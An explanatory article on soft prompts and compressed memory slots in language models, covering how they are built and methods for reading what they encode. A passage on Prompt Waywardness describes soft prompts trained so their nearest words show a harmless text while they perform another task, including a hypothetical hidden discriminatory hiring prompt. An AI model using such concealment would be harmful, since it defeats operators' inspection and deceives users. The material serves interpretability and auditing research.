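# What soft prompts and compressed memory slots in language models encode, and how to check

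## What soft prompts and memory slots are

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and people usually steer it with text, such as an instruction, a question or a document to consult. The network first converts each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so a developer can also skip the words and supply vectors directly. A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of such vectors that training has adjusted until the model performs some task well. Developers who use soft prompts don't have to train a separate copy of the model for each task. A *memory slot* is a vector that a second network, the *compressor*, produces from a given text for a language model to take as input in place of the text. Memory slots save input space and computing time when the text is long.

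Soft prompts and memory slots are both made of vectors, each a list of a few thousand decimal numbers. Asking what a vector "contains" can mean asking what information it carries, what the model does with that information, or what a person can read from it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a slot may carry a telephone number that the model never uses in an answer, and a soft prompt may change a model's behaviour through a property that nobody has been able to describe.

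### From words to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table that has one row per vocabulary token. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) notes that embeddings in Meta's Llama models have at least 2,048 numbers, and larger models have longer ones. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the vector at each position into a new one, called a hidden state, and the model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

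Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, the model computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the values at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model generates, so it stores them in a key-value cache. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) point out in their survey of memory compression, *What to Keep, What to Forget*, that after a hundred thousand tokens this cache can take up more of the processor's memory than the model's weights. This is why researchers are interested in replacing many positions with a few.

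Only the table lookup involves words. Every later step accepts any vector of the right length, whether or not it matches a row of the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, describe their method as removing the restriction that the prompt come from the model's frozen embeddings and giving the prompt its own parameters. There are many more possible vectors than tokens. A choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 32,768 bits. Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, add that a learned vector can interpolate between many token embeddings and so represent something more abstract than any single token. They offer this as a reason to expect the method to work, but they did not measure it.

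### Cross-entropy, teacher forcing and greedy decoding

Nearly every training procedure and test in this field scores a text by the probabilities that a model gives to its tokens. Suppose that a vector *v* should make a model write the three-token text "Meet at noon". The numbers here are invented. With *v* as its input, the model gives "Meet" a probability of 0.9. The tester now supplies the correct word "Meet", and the model gives "at" 0.4 and "on" 0.5. The tester supplies the correct "at", and the model gives "noon" 0.8. Feeding in the correct preceding tokens at each step, whatever the model would have chosen, is *teacher forcing*. The *cross-entropy* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the correct tokens:

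$$-\log_2 0.9-\log_2 0.4-\log_2 0.8\;\approx\;0.15+1.32+0.32\;\approx\;1.8\text{ bits},$$

or 0.6 bits per token. For a text of *n* tokens the general form is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(t_i\mid v,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Papers often report the same thing as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the bits per token, here about 1.5.

In *greedy decoding*, the model instead takes the most probable token each time and continues from its own choice. It writes "Meet", then "on", and then probably "Monday". Only one of the three tokens would then be right, although under teacher forcing the model ranked the correct token first at two of the three positions. So a model can have low cross-entropy and still generate the wrong text, and one narrow miss can make all the later tokens wrong.

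The score also needs a baseline, which is the same model without *v*. If that model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, the text takes 13.3 bits to encode, 11.5 more than with *v*. This difference is the *information gain*. A stock phrase takes few bits even without a vector, so reproducing one is weak evidence of what the vector holds.

### Soft prompts

Lester and colleagues worked with T5, a Google model that maps an input text, such as a passage with a question, to an output text, such as "yes" or "no". T5 embeds the *n* input tokens as a matrix of *n* rows. The method adds *p* rows, called the soft prompt, above these and runs the model on all *p* + *n* rows. The loss is the cross-entropy of the correct answer. Training computes how each number in the model affects that loss but changes only the numbers in the soft prompt.

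Lester and colleagues use prompts of 100 vectors by default and train each for 30,000 steps on a single task. They start training from random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, or the embeddings of the possible answers. A five-vector prompt for the largest T5 has 20,480 numbers, while the model has 11 billion. With this model, soft prompts performed as well as full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, and even a one-vector prompt gave strong results.

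The loss depends only on the answers. It has no term for how closely the vectors resemble words, and two quite different prompts can reach the same loss.

### Crammed vectors

The same kind of optimisation can make a model reproduce a specific text instead of performing a task. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* places one or more trainable vectors in front of a frozen model and adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy of the text until the model writes it out. A single vector can produce up to 1,568 tokens. This reference calls a vector trained this way a *crammed vector*.

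Chevalier and colleagues describe an earlier, related method that Wingate and colleagues tried in 2022. It sampled continuations of a text from the model, then trained vectors until the model predicted those continuations as it would have with the text in context. These vectors kept high-level information about the text. Both methods need a new optimisation from scratch for each text, which the survey *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2024) counts as the main limit of Wingate's approach. Crammed vectors are therefore more useful for getting an idea of what an input vector can hold when optimised for a single text than for storing texts.

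### Memory slots, and how ICAE writes them

Developers train a compressor once, on many texts, and it can then turn a new text into vectors in one pass, without further training. The standard example is the In-context Autoencoder (ICAE), which Ge, Hu and colleagues built on Llama and described in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023).

ICAE uses two versions of one language model. The compressor is the model plus LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices that change its behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The *reader model* is the original model, unchanged. To compress a text of up to 512 tokens, ICAE appends 128 memory tokens, whose embeddings are trainable, and runs the compressor over the whole sequence. The memory token positions collect information from the text through attention, and the compressor's output vectors at these positions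 are the memory slots. The slots then enter the reader where word embeddings normally would. For a 512-token text, the *compression ratio*, source tokens divided by vectors, is 512/128, or 4.

Two losses drive the first phase of training. For the autoencoding loss a marker follows the slots, and the reader has to reproduce the source text $w_1,\dots,w_L$ from the slots $\tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_k$. Training maximises

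$$P(w_1,\dots,w_L\mid \tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_k),$$

which amounts to minimising the teacher-forced cross-entropy of the source. For the continuation loss the reader has to predict the text that came next in the original document, and training maximises

$$P(w_{L+1},\dots,w_{L+N}\mid \tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_k).$$

In both cases, training updates only the LoRA matrices and the embeddings of the special tokens, which add about 1% to the model's parameters. Ge and colleagues added the second loss because they expected autoencoding alone to generalise poorly.

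Autoencoding penalises losing any token, whether it belongs to a serial number or states the topic, while continuation penalises only losing what helps to predict the following text, which a serial number seldom does. After this first phase, the reader could restore texts of up to about 300 tokens almost word for word, which makes ICAE the natural subject for reconstruction tests. A second phase changes what the compressor is rewarded for keeping, by training it on some 240,000 triples of text, prompt and response with a loss on the response alone.

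### Gist tokens, AutoCompressor, 500xCompressor and xRAG

Four other designs appear repeatedly in the evidence. Mu, Li and Goodman introduced gist tokens in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), Chevalier and colleagues introduced AutoCompressor, and Li, Su and Collier introduced 500xCompressor in *500xCompressor* (2024). The fourth design, from *xRAG* (2024), is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection for a relevant passage and puts it before the question.

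| Design | Trained part | What the reader model receives | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | LoRA in the compressor, special-token embeddings | 128 input vectors | Source text and its continuation, later responses |
| Gist tokens | The whole model | Keys and values at every layer for 1 to 10 tokens | Correct response to an instruction |
| AutoCompressor | The whole model, or LoRA and summary-token embeddings | 50 input vectors per segment | Every token of a long document |
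| 500xCompressor | LoRA in the compressor | Keys and values at every layer for 1, 4 or 16 tokens | Source text, later answers |
| xRAG | A small projector | 1 input vector per passage | Source text, later answers and agreement with the full-text model |

Gisting trains a model to compress an instruction into one or more gist tokens. The prompt contains the instruction, then the gist tokens, then the input to which the instruction applies. A mask stops everything after the gist tokens from attending to anything before them, so the instruction can affect the response only through the gist tokens' keys and values. Mu and colleagues reached compression ratios of up to 26 by replacing each instruction with a single gist token, but the human-written instructions in their tests averaged only about 26 tokens. On those instructions, a Llama model with one gist token had a win rate of 45.8% against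 a model given the full instruction, where 50% would mean parity.

AutoCompressor splits a long document into segments of up to 2,048 tokens and adds 50 summary tokens after each one. It places the model's outputs at those tokens, called summary vectors, before all later segments. The loss is the average cross-entropy over the whole document. It has no term for reconstructing the source, so training favors keeping a name from the first segment only if the name makes later text easier to predict. The training signal also has a short range, because Chevalier and colleagues stop the gradient after two compression steps to save memory. They assume that predicting the adjacent segment is enough to learn what to keep.

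500xCompressor uses similar losses to ICAE, but its compressor passes on the keys and values from every layer instead of one output vector per memory token. Li, Su and Collier use it to compress up to 480 tokens into a single token. This ratio counts positions without accounting for their size. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they used, one token's keys and values contain 65,536 numbers, while an input vector contains 4,096. Capacity figures for 500xCompressor and ICAE are therefore not directly comparable.

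xRAG has no compressor of its own. Search systems already store one embedding for each passage, which they obtained by training on matching pairs of questions and documents. A two-layer projector turns this embedding into a vector that the reader model can take as input, in place of a passage of 180 tokens on average. The search system and the reader both stay frozen. Training first asks for the passage back, in the guise of a paraphrase. It then combines the cross-entropy of correct answers with a penalty for any divergence between the reader's predictions from the vector and its predictions from the full passage. Since the projector works from the search embedding alone, it cannot restore a detail which that embedding left out.

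### What there is to check against

A tester can check a memory slot against the text the compressor made it from. In a *reconstruction* test, the reader model writes out that text from the slot, and the tester counts the differences from the original. The tester can also measure the reader model's cross-entropy on the original text, or ask it questions that the text answers. The same tests apply to a crammed vector, since it is also built from a known text.

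A soft prompt is learned from thousands of pairs of inputs and answers, so it has no source text to check a description against. A description can be tested only through the model's behaviour. Suppose someone describes a soft prompt as "decide whether the review is positive". One can check that the model sorts reviews this way with the soft prompt, and that it does the same when given the description instead. But the vectors may also encode the preferred answer format or some quirk of the training set, and there is no document in which to look that up.

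Gist tokens fall between the two cases. They have a source, the instruction, but they were trained only to produce the response, not to preserve the instruction's wording. A memory slot can also lack an available source. If a system deletes the text after compressing it, a tester has to check the compressor on other texts and assume that it treated the deleted text the same way.

### Where compression stands in 2026

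Recent work either trains everything together at large scale or trains almost nothing. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, June 2026) takes the first approach. It paired a compressor of 0.6 billion parameters with a reader of 4 billion and trained each pair on nearly 400 billion tokens, at compression ratios of 4, 8 and 16. The compressor averages its hidden states over each block of tokens to get one vector per block. Training first updates only the adapter between the two networks, then the compressor as well, and finally the reader too. The loss covers only the uncompressed text between compressed stretches, and additional examples require the reader to reproduce the compressed text. In early experiments, a frozen reader did substantially worse. Because the vectors suit this one retrained reader, any test of their contents has to use it.

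At a ratio of 4, the system scored above its uncompressed base model on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Li, McLeish and colleagues also let the model compress its own reasoning as it went, turning every 512 tokens into 32 vectors. It solved 90.5% of the problems in the MATH test set, compared with 92.5% when the reasoning stayed in text. Exact retrieval was harder at a ratio of 16. When they gave the model a tool that fetches the original text of a chosen segment, its scores on finding single planted facts at that ratio rose markedly. Evidently the model could not recover all of those facts from the vectors alone, and the tool works only if the original text is kept.

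In *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build the compressor from frozen copies of the reader's two lowest layers and train only a single linear map on top, with 12.8 million parameters for a reader of 7 billion. The loss is the teacher-forced cross-entropy of the target text plus a penalty for departing from the predictions the reader would make with the full text. The reader then answers directly from the vectors. Xu and colleagues present this as a difference from ICAE, which they describe as turning its vectors back into text before answering. In Ge and colleagues' own account, however, ICAE's reader also answers from the slots, and rebuilding the text is only a training task and a test.

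LatentPress's main result is on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations, where the reader answered 50.4% correctly at a compression ratio of 7.7 and 49.0% from the full text. But LatentPress compressed only the assistant's turns, and the user's turns went in as ordinary token embeddings. When Xu and colleagues compressed every turn at one rate, accuracy fell to between 6% and 12%, so the higher score depended heavily on the uncompressed text. In the same comparison, ICAE answered 54.8% of questions about facts the user had stated, at a ratio of 4.1, compared with 94.6% from the full text. LatentPress did compress everything in its tests on long documents, where the 7-billion-parameter reader scored 49.1 at a ratio of 4 and 37.8 at 16, compared with 43.8 from the full text. These compressors were trained on questions from the same datasets and the full-text reader was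 not, so compression alone does not explain the gain at a ratio of 4.

Such vectors are beginning to replace text in the memories of AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps using tools. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) cites two systems, MemGen and NextMem, that keep an agent's history as continuous vectors. In *One Token per Multimodal Evidence*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues propose a memory that replaces each stored text or image with a single vector.

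An operator can open a plain-text memory file, find that the assistant has noted the wrong allergy or copied an instruction from a hostile web page, and correct the line. A memory made of vectors has no such line to correct, and Xu and colleagues list among their limitations that their vectors are "less interpretable and harder to debug than text". Compression also discards details before anyone has asked a question. Colaco and Lahjouji trace a common failure to this, in which a later question needs a detail that the system has discarded and cannot recover. They find that researchers have almost never measured what happens when an agent compresses the same memory repeatedly. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, raises the problem of deletion. A system that has to forget a person's data must also find every representation derived from it and be able to verify that the data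 are gone, which for a vector requires some way of finding out what it holds.

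## Matching the vectors to their nearest words

The oldest way to read a learned vector is to list the vocabulary words whose embeddings lie closest to it. This requires no further training, only comparing the vector with each row of the embedding table. Researchers have mostly applied it to soft prompts, hoping the closest words would form something like an instruction.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a learned vector $v$ and the embedding $e_w$ of a word $w$, it is

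$$\cos(v,e_w)=\frac{v\cdot e_w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert e_w\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words with two-number embeddings, "film" at (3, 4), "good" at (4, 3) and "tax" at (−4, 3). Each embedding has length 5. A learned vector (5, 12) has length 13, so its cosine similarity to "film" is (15 + 48)/65, or 0.97. Its similarity is 0.86 to "good" and 0.25 to "tax", so the check matches it to "film".

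Cosine similarity ignores length, so (5, 12) and (10, 24) have the same nearest words even though they are different inputs to the model. Every vector also has a nearest word, however poor the match, so a list of nearest words means little without their similarity scores. If 128,000 embeddings of 4,096 numbers pointed in random directions, a random vector's similarity to most of them would be within about 0.03 of zero, but its best match would still reach about 0.07.

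### Word clusters, class labels and topics

Lester and colleagues looked up the five nearest words for each vector in their trained prompts. The five were usually forms of one word, such as "Technology" and "technologies", or near-synonyms, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors from the embedding space did not show such clusters, so Lester and colleagues concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations. However, the words made little sense when read in order.

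The possible answers to a task often appeared among the vectors' nearest neighbours. Where a vector started from the embedding of an answer, this may only mean that it did not move far. But the answers also appeared when the vectors started from random numbers or common words, usually as neighbours of several vectors at once, which is better evidence that training put them there. Lester and colleagues suggest that the model learns to store the expected outputs in the prompt for reference.

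In prompts of 100 vectors, several positions often had the same nearest word. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have more vectors than the task needs, or that it may lack the sequential structure that would tie information to one position. Vectors with the same nearest word are not necessarily interchangeable. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) examined related vectors that a network computes from a graph. These vectors were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but the model was still somewhat sensitive to the small remaining differences. One variant prevented the collapse but scored 57.76 on a benchmark where always choosing the most common answer scores 58.8.

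Many of the words nearest to the prompt vectors for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, were ones like "science", "technology" and "engineering". About 20% of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may prime the model to read its input in a scientific context, but say this needs more investigation. The words could equally be left over from the training questions and have little effect on the answers. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to change those vectors and measure the effect on the model's answers.

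A vector's nearest words also depend a lot on where training starts. By default, Lester and colleagues started a few vectors from the embeddings of the answers and the rest from those of common words. A vector that starts at "technology" is already close to "technologies" before training, so the untrained starting vectors would have been a better control than random ones.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained single vectors that each make the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 or Llama 3 model reply in a given language, length or format. The nearest word to the vector for French was "French", and the language vectors had similarities of 0.44 to 0.52 with their languages' names. But each vector had started as the average embedding of the words in its own instruction. Another vector, for combining two behaviours, started at zero, and training pushed it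 to be at right angles to the others. Its nearest words had similarities of only 0.09 to 0.10, which the paper calls near-random and attributes to this design. *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam, 2024) also found that the starting distribution strongly affects where the vectors end up.

### Prompt Waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked how badly the nearest words can mislead. They tried to train soft prompts that do one task well while their nearest words spell out a text about something else. To do so, they chose a target text $t$ of $L$ tokens and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

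$$\ell'(p)=\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2}{L}.$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the loss of soft prompt $p$ on the task, and $E(t)$ is the sequence of embeddings of the target text. The penalty grows as the vectors move away from those embeddings. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary prompt training, while a very large $\gamma$ would keep the vectors at the text's embeddings and ruin task performance. Khashabi and colleagues found 0.01 a reasonable setting for all their tasks. They started training from the target text's own embeddings and defined each vector's nearest word as the one whose embedding had the largest dot product with it.

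They used five classification tasks and GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Their 62 target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text corpus. For each target, they also trained a prompt of the same length without the penalty. The last column below gives the overlap between the nearest words and the target text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Overlap with target text (F1, %) |
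|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5: film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews: topic of a news story | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj: subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC: type of answer wanted | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The relative loss in accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.3%. An overlap of 94% or more generally meant that only one word didn't match. One prompt for SST-5 matched, token for token, a line of computer code that keeps a number between two limits, and it classified reviews about as well as an ordinary prompt. Where the match was imperfect, a word related to the task sometimes appeared, such as "terrible" in prompts for film reviews or "Category" in one for news. Other unintended words were "GoPro" and "Messi".

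A target text that described the task correctly gave no advantage. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five accurate definitions of each task and trained prompts to match them. These prompts were on average about 1.5% less accurate than unpenalised prompts, the same drop as with irrelevant texts. The method worked less well with four-token targets, where the overlap stayed below 60%, but from about seven tokens on the loss in accuracy was marginal.

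Khashabi and colleagues explain the result in two steps. First, infinitely many vectors share each nearest word. In the three-word example above, "film" points at 53°, "good" at 37° and "tax" at 143°, so "film" is the nearest word for every direction between 45° and 98°. The general proof draws a ball around a word's embedding, with a radius of half the distance to the closest other embedding. Every vector inside the ball is closer to that word than to any other. This proof holds for any true distance measure, and a second proof extends the conclusion to nearly all possible ways of assigning vectors to words.

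This shows that many prompts can map to the same text, but not that they include one for each task. To explain why they might, Khashabi and colleagues point to the network's depth. The vectors enter before the first layer, and a deep network can compute very different outputs from inputs that lie close together. On SST-2, the loss in accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. That fits the explanation, but the larger GPT-2 models are also wider, so the comparison does not isolate depth.

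Inferring a prompt's function from its nearest words assumes that vectors close to a text make the model behave as the text would. Khashabi and colleagues used the same 62 texts for all five tasks, so the nearest words alone could not have shown which task a prompt performed. They describe a developer who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless description made of its nearest words. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority group, and customers who tried it on a few applications might not notice.

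However, these prompts were trained to mislead, using a penalty that ordinary prompt training doesn't have. The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to find, but not how often an ordinary prompt's nearest words mislead. Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), for example, credits Khashabi and colleagues with showing that such readings are "often misleading". An ordinary prompt's nearest words can still suggest guesses worth testing, as the class labels in Lester and colleagues' prompts did. But they are useless as a safety check on a prompt from someone with a reason to hide what it does.

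### Where soft prompts lie

Khashabi and colleagues kept their vectors close to real words. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts trained without that constraint tend to occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They warned that reading these soft prompts as ordinary prompts may therefore be misleading, and argued that uninterpretable prompts could open a deployed model to malicious manipulation.

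The nearest-word check is also weak because a vector close to a word may do something unrelated to it, and a vector far from every word has a nearest word that hardly resembles it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), an article on a researcher's own website, gives an example with a known answer. Four vectors trained to make Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, behave as it does when told "Be concise" closed 97% of the gap between the model's predictions with and without that instruction. Their nearest words were "London" and words for "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became" in Bengali, Chinese and Korean. None of these has to do with brevity, and their similarities to the vectors, all about 0.09, are close to what chance would give.

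The same article also examined the hidden states that the soft prompt produces in later layers, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's hidden states from a dictionary of features found in ordinary text. At layer 17, the rebuilding error for the conciseness prompt was roughly 50 times that for random tokens, so the hidden states were unlike those of normal text. A second soft prompt for the same model, which made it answer in Spanish, produced hidden states much closer to those of normal text at every layer.

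Sedov and colleagues found that models can work effectively with embeddings from completely new regions, so a soft prompt can work even if it lies outside the region of natural language. A vector's position is therefore a poor guide to whether it works, as well as to what it does.

### Training for readable prompts

One could reward readability during training to avoid unreadable prompts, but Khashabi and colleagues warned that this might fail. If the training objective multiplies task performance by the fluency of the nearest words, a prompt can score high by performing the task while its nearest words form fluent but irrelevant text. The objective doesn't require those words to relate to the task.

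Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, tried adding such a term. They first defined two criteria for an interpretable prompt. *Faithfulness* requires that the nearest words capture what the vectors do, and *scrutability* that a person can understand those words. They propose three measures of faithfulness. One is the average squared distance from each vector $p_i$ to its nearest word embedding,

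$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\min_{w} D(e_w,p_i)^2.$$

The other measures compare the model's raw output scores, or its task performance, when it receives the vectors and when it receives their nearest words. The measure of scrutability is the perplexity of the nearest words under GPT-2 XL, on the assumption that text to which a language model assigns high probability is also easier for people to read.

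Khashabi and colleagues' prompts could do well on distance and perplexity even though their text has nothing to do with the task, because the vectors lie close to their nearest words by design and many of those words form fluent English. Giving the model the words in place of the vectors would presumably reveal the problem, since text such as a line of computer code is unlikely to make GPT-2 classify film reviews. Comparing outputs is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two prompts can reach the same accuracy with different errors.

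The training objective that Patel and colleagues wrote down is

$$J(p)=\ell(p)+\lambda\,\text{Perplexity}(w_1,\dots,w_L),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_L$ are the nearest words and $\lambda$ sets the weight of readability. They planned to optimise it with PEZ, short for Hard Prompts Made Easy. At each step PEZ replaces the continuous vectors with their nearest word embeddings, computes the gradient there and applies it to the continuous vectors. The finished prompt consists of real words, so its distance to the nearest words is zero.

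Patel and colleagues never reached the step of adding the readability term. With T5-small on BoolQ, PEZ reached 38% accuracy, the same as no prompt at all, while the best ordinary soft prompt reached 62%. They took this as a failure of PEZ to converge. But about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model would score about 62% by always answering "yes" and 38% by always answering "no". The soft prompt may have learned only to make the model answer "yes". Its nearest words are consistent with this, since "yes" recurs throughout them, although most are a jumble of Romanian.

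Patel and colleagues measured the trade-off with a second method, RLPrompt, which searches for prompts made of words from the start. A small trainable network inside a frozen language model writes candidate prompts, and reinforcement learning rewards those that improve accuracy. Patel and colleagues added a penalty for the prompt's perplexity to the reward. On film reviews, with DistilGPT2 performing the task, a five-token prompt trained for accuracy alone, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", reached 81%. With a small weight on perplexity, the prompt was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" and accuracy fell to 71%. When only low perplexity was rewarded, the prompt was "Site Style Set Style :" and accuracy was 50%, which is chance. With 15-token prompts, the accuracies were 78%, 69% and 50%.

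The words did become more common, but they were mostly computing terms with no connection to reviews, and they changed from one stage of training to the next. One 15-token prompt consisted almost entirely of "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times. Repetition makes text easy for a language model to predict, so it lowers perplexity without making the prompt any clearer. On a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in another style, the penalty lowered the score for preserved content by only about 10%. Individual words became easier to recognise, from fragments like "Ggrated" to words like "description", but the prompts as a whole showed no consistency.

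These results are too narrow to establish the fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance that Patel and colleagues claim. RLPrompt's prompts are already text, so the experiment measures how making a text prompt more predictable affects accuracy. It does not test whether anyone can read a soft prompt. The accuracy at the far end of the range is also uninformative, because training there ignored accuracy. Patel and colleagues suspect that perplexity may be a flawed measure of readability, and they consider the possibility that a soft prompt cannot be meaningfully interpreted as a prompt at all.

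### From small models to large ones

Khashabi and colleagues' result probably carries over to larger models. The argument that many vectors share one nearest word does not depend on a model's size, and within the GPT-2 family, misleading prompts reduced performance less as models grew. This is still an extrapolation, because their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The examples from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 confirm only that poor matches still occur in much newer models, since nobody trained those vectors to imitate a chosen text.

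Patel and colleagues' trade-off between readability and accuracy is harder to extend to current models. Their models, T5-small and DistilGPT2, each have fewer than 100 million parameters. DistilGPT2 was not trained to follow instructions, so a clear request to judge a review may help it no more than a string of computing terms. If so, a search for accuracy would not favor the request. A current model does follow such requests, so a readable prompt may reduce its accuracy less.

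Some behaviour is nevertheless hard to produce with words, even in recent models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to reproduce what reinforcement learning had taught models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. For mathematics with a GPT-OSS model, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the original model's predictions and those of the version trained by reinforcement learning, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions meant to have the same effect closed at most 2.1% of the gap. A description such as "check your intermediate results" can therefore be largely correct about a soft prompt but fail to reproduce its effect when used as an instruction.

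## Asking the model to describe a soft prompt

Nearest-word matching treats each vector separately, before the model has processed it. But a soft prompt affects the model's answers only through the hidden states that the layers compute from it, so researchers have tried to make the model describe those hidden states in ordinary language. Such a description, called a *verbalisation*, can draw on all the vectors together and can be shorter than the prompt. A language model can write a plausible description of nearly anything, though, so how far a verbalisation can be trusted depends largely on how the researchers check it.

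### Patchscopes and InSPEcT

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general method for getting a model to describe its own hidden states. The method copies a hidden state from one run of the model into a second run on a different text, which is known as *patching*. Suppose the first text ends in "Alexander the Great" and the second is "Tell me facts about X". The model processes the second text normally up to a chosen layer, where the experimenter replaces the hidden state at "X" with the one from "Great". The model then continues through the remaining layers and writes its answer.

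If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ in the first run, and $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the one at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ in the second, the operation is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}\leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged, or convert it when the two runs use different models. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in the vector for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive early layers, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally the king.

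The second run doesn't contain the first text, so anything specific to that text must have come through the patched vector. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the remaining layers can add information. If a model writes "Paris" after receiving a hidden state for "France", the capital may have been in the vector, or the vector may have held only the country and a later layer added the capital.

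Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, adapted Patchscopes to soft prompts under the name InSPEcT. For a soft prompt of $n$ vectors, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the $n$ hidden states at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few classification tasks with their class labels and ends in $n$ placeholders, each an "x".
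3. Run the model on this second prompt up to a chosen layer, which may differ from the first, and replace the placeholders' hidden states with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model finish the run and generate text.

One of the listed tasks is to identify the emotion in a text, with the labels joy, sadness, anger and fear. Each example gives a task description followed by labels, and the model should continue this pattern if it processes the patched hidden states as one more task. Ramati and colleagues wrote eight example tasks, none of which they used for evaluation, and used three different selections of them to read each soft prompt.

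### What InSPEcT recovered

Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on Llama models of 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the same five classification tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. For each task they trained twelve prompts, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors. They also saved copies during training so they could read a prompt at different stages of learning.

They scored the descriptions in two ways. *Class Rate* is the share of the task's class labels that appear in the description. *ROUGE-1* measures the overlap in single words between the description and a reference description, after removing words like "the" and "of". They compared each description with eight to ten references and kept the best score. For example, "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative" reduces to five words, and the reference "Is the sentiment of this sentence positive or negative?"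 reduces to four. They share three words, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.67 when precision and recall count equally.

The best descriptions included every class label and reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. One of them, the sentence about sentiment in the example above, came from a prompt of 14 vectors trained on film reviews. A prompt of 56 vectors trained on news stories produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which are the four topics in that dataset.

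But a high score doesn't guarantee a good description. Four graduate students rated 218 of the descriptions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1. Of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 of at least 0.8, the students gave 18 a rating of 2 and only four the top rating. A bad description can get a high Class Rate even more easily. For the task of telling subjective from objective sentences, one description read "the objective of this exercise is to assess the subjective value of the answer". It contains both labels but doesn't describe a classification task. Class Rate also doesn't penalize descriptions for including labels that don't belong.

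With the 7-billion-parameter model, both scores rose with the prompt's accuracy for every task and prompt length. Longer prompts were also easier to interpret. Ramati and colleagues suggest this is because each vector in a longer prompt encodes fewer features of the task, but they did not test that explanation. The larger models showed similar trends, except for a small drop in scores among the most accurate prompts, which Ramati and colleagues attribute to the prompts with only seven vectors.

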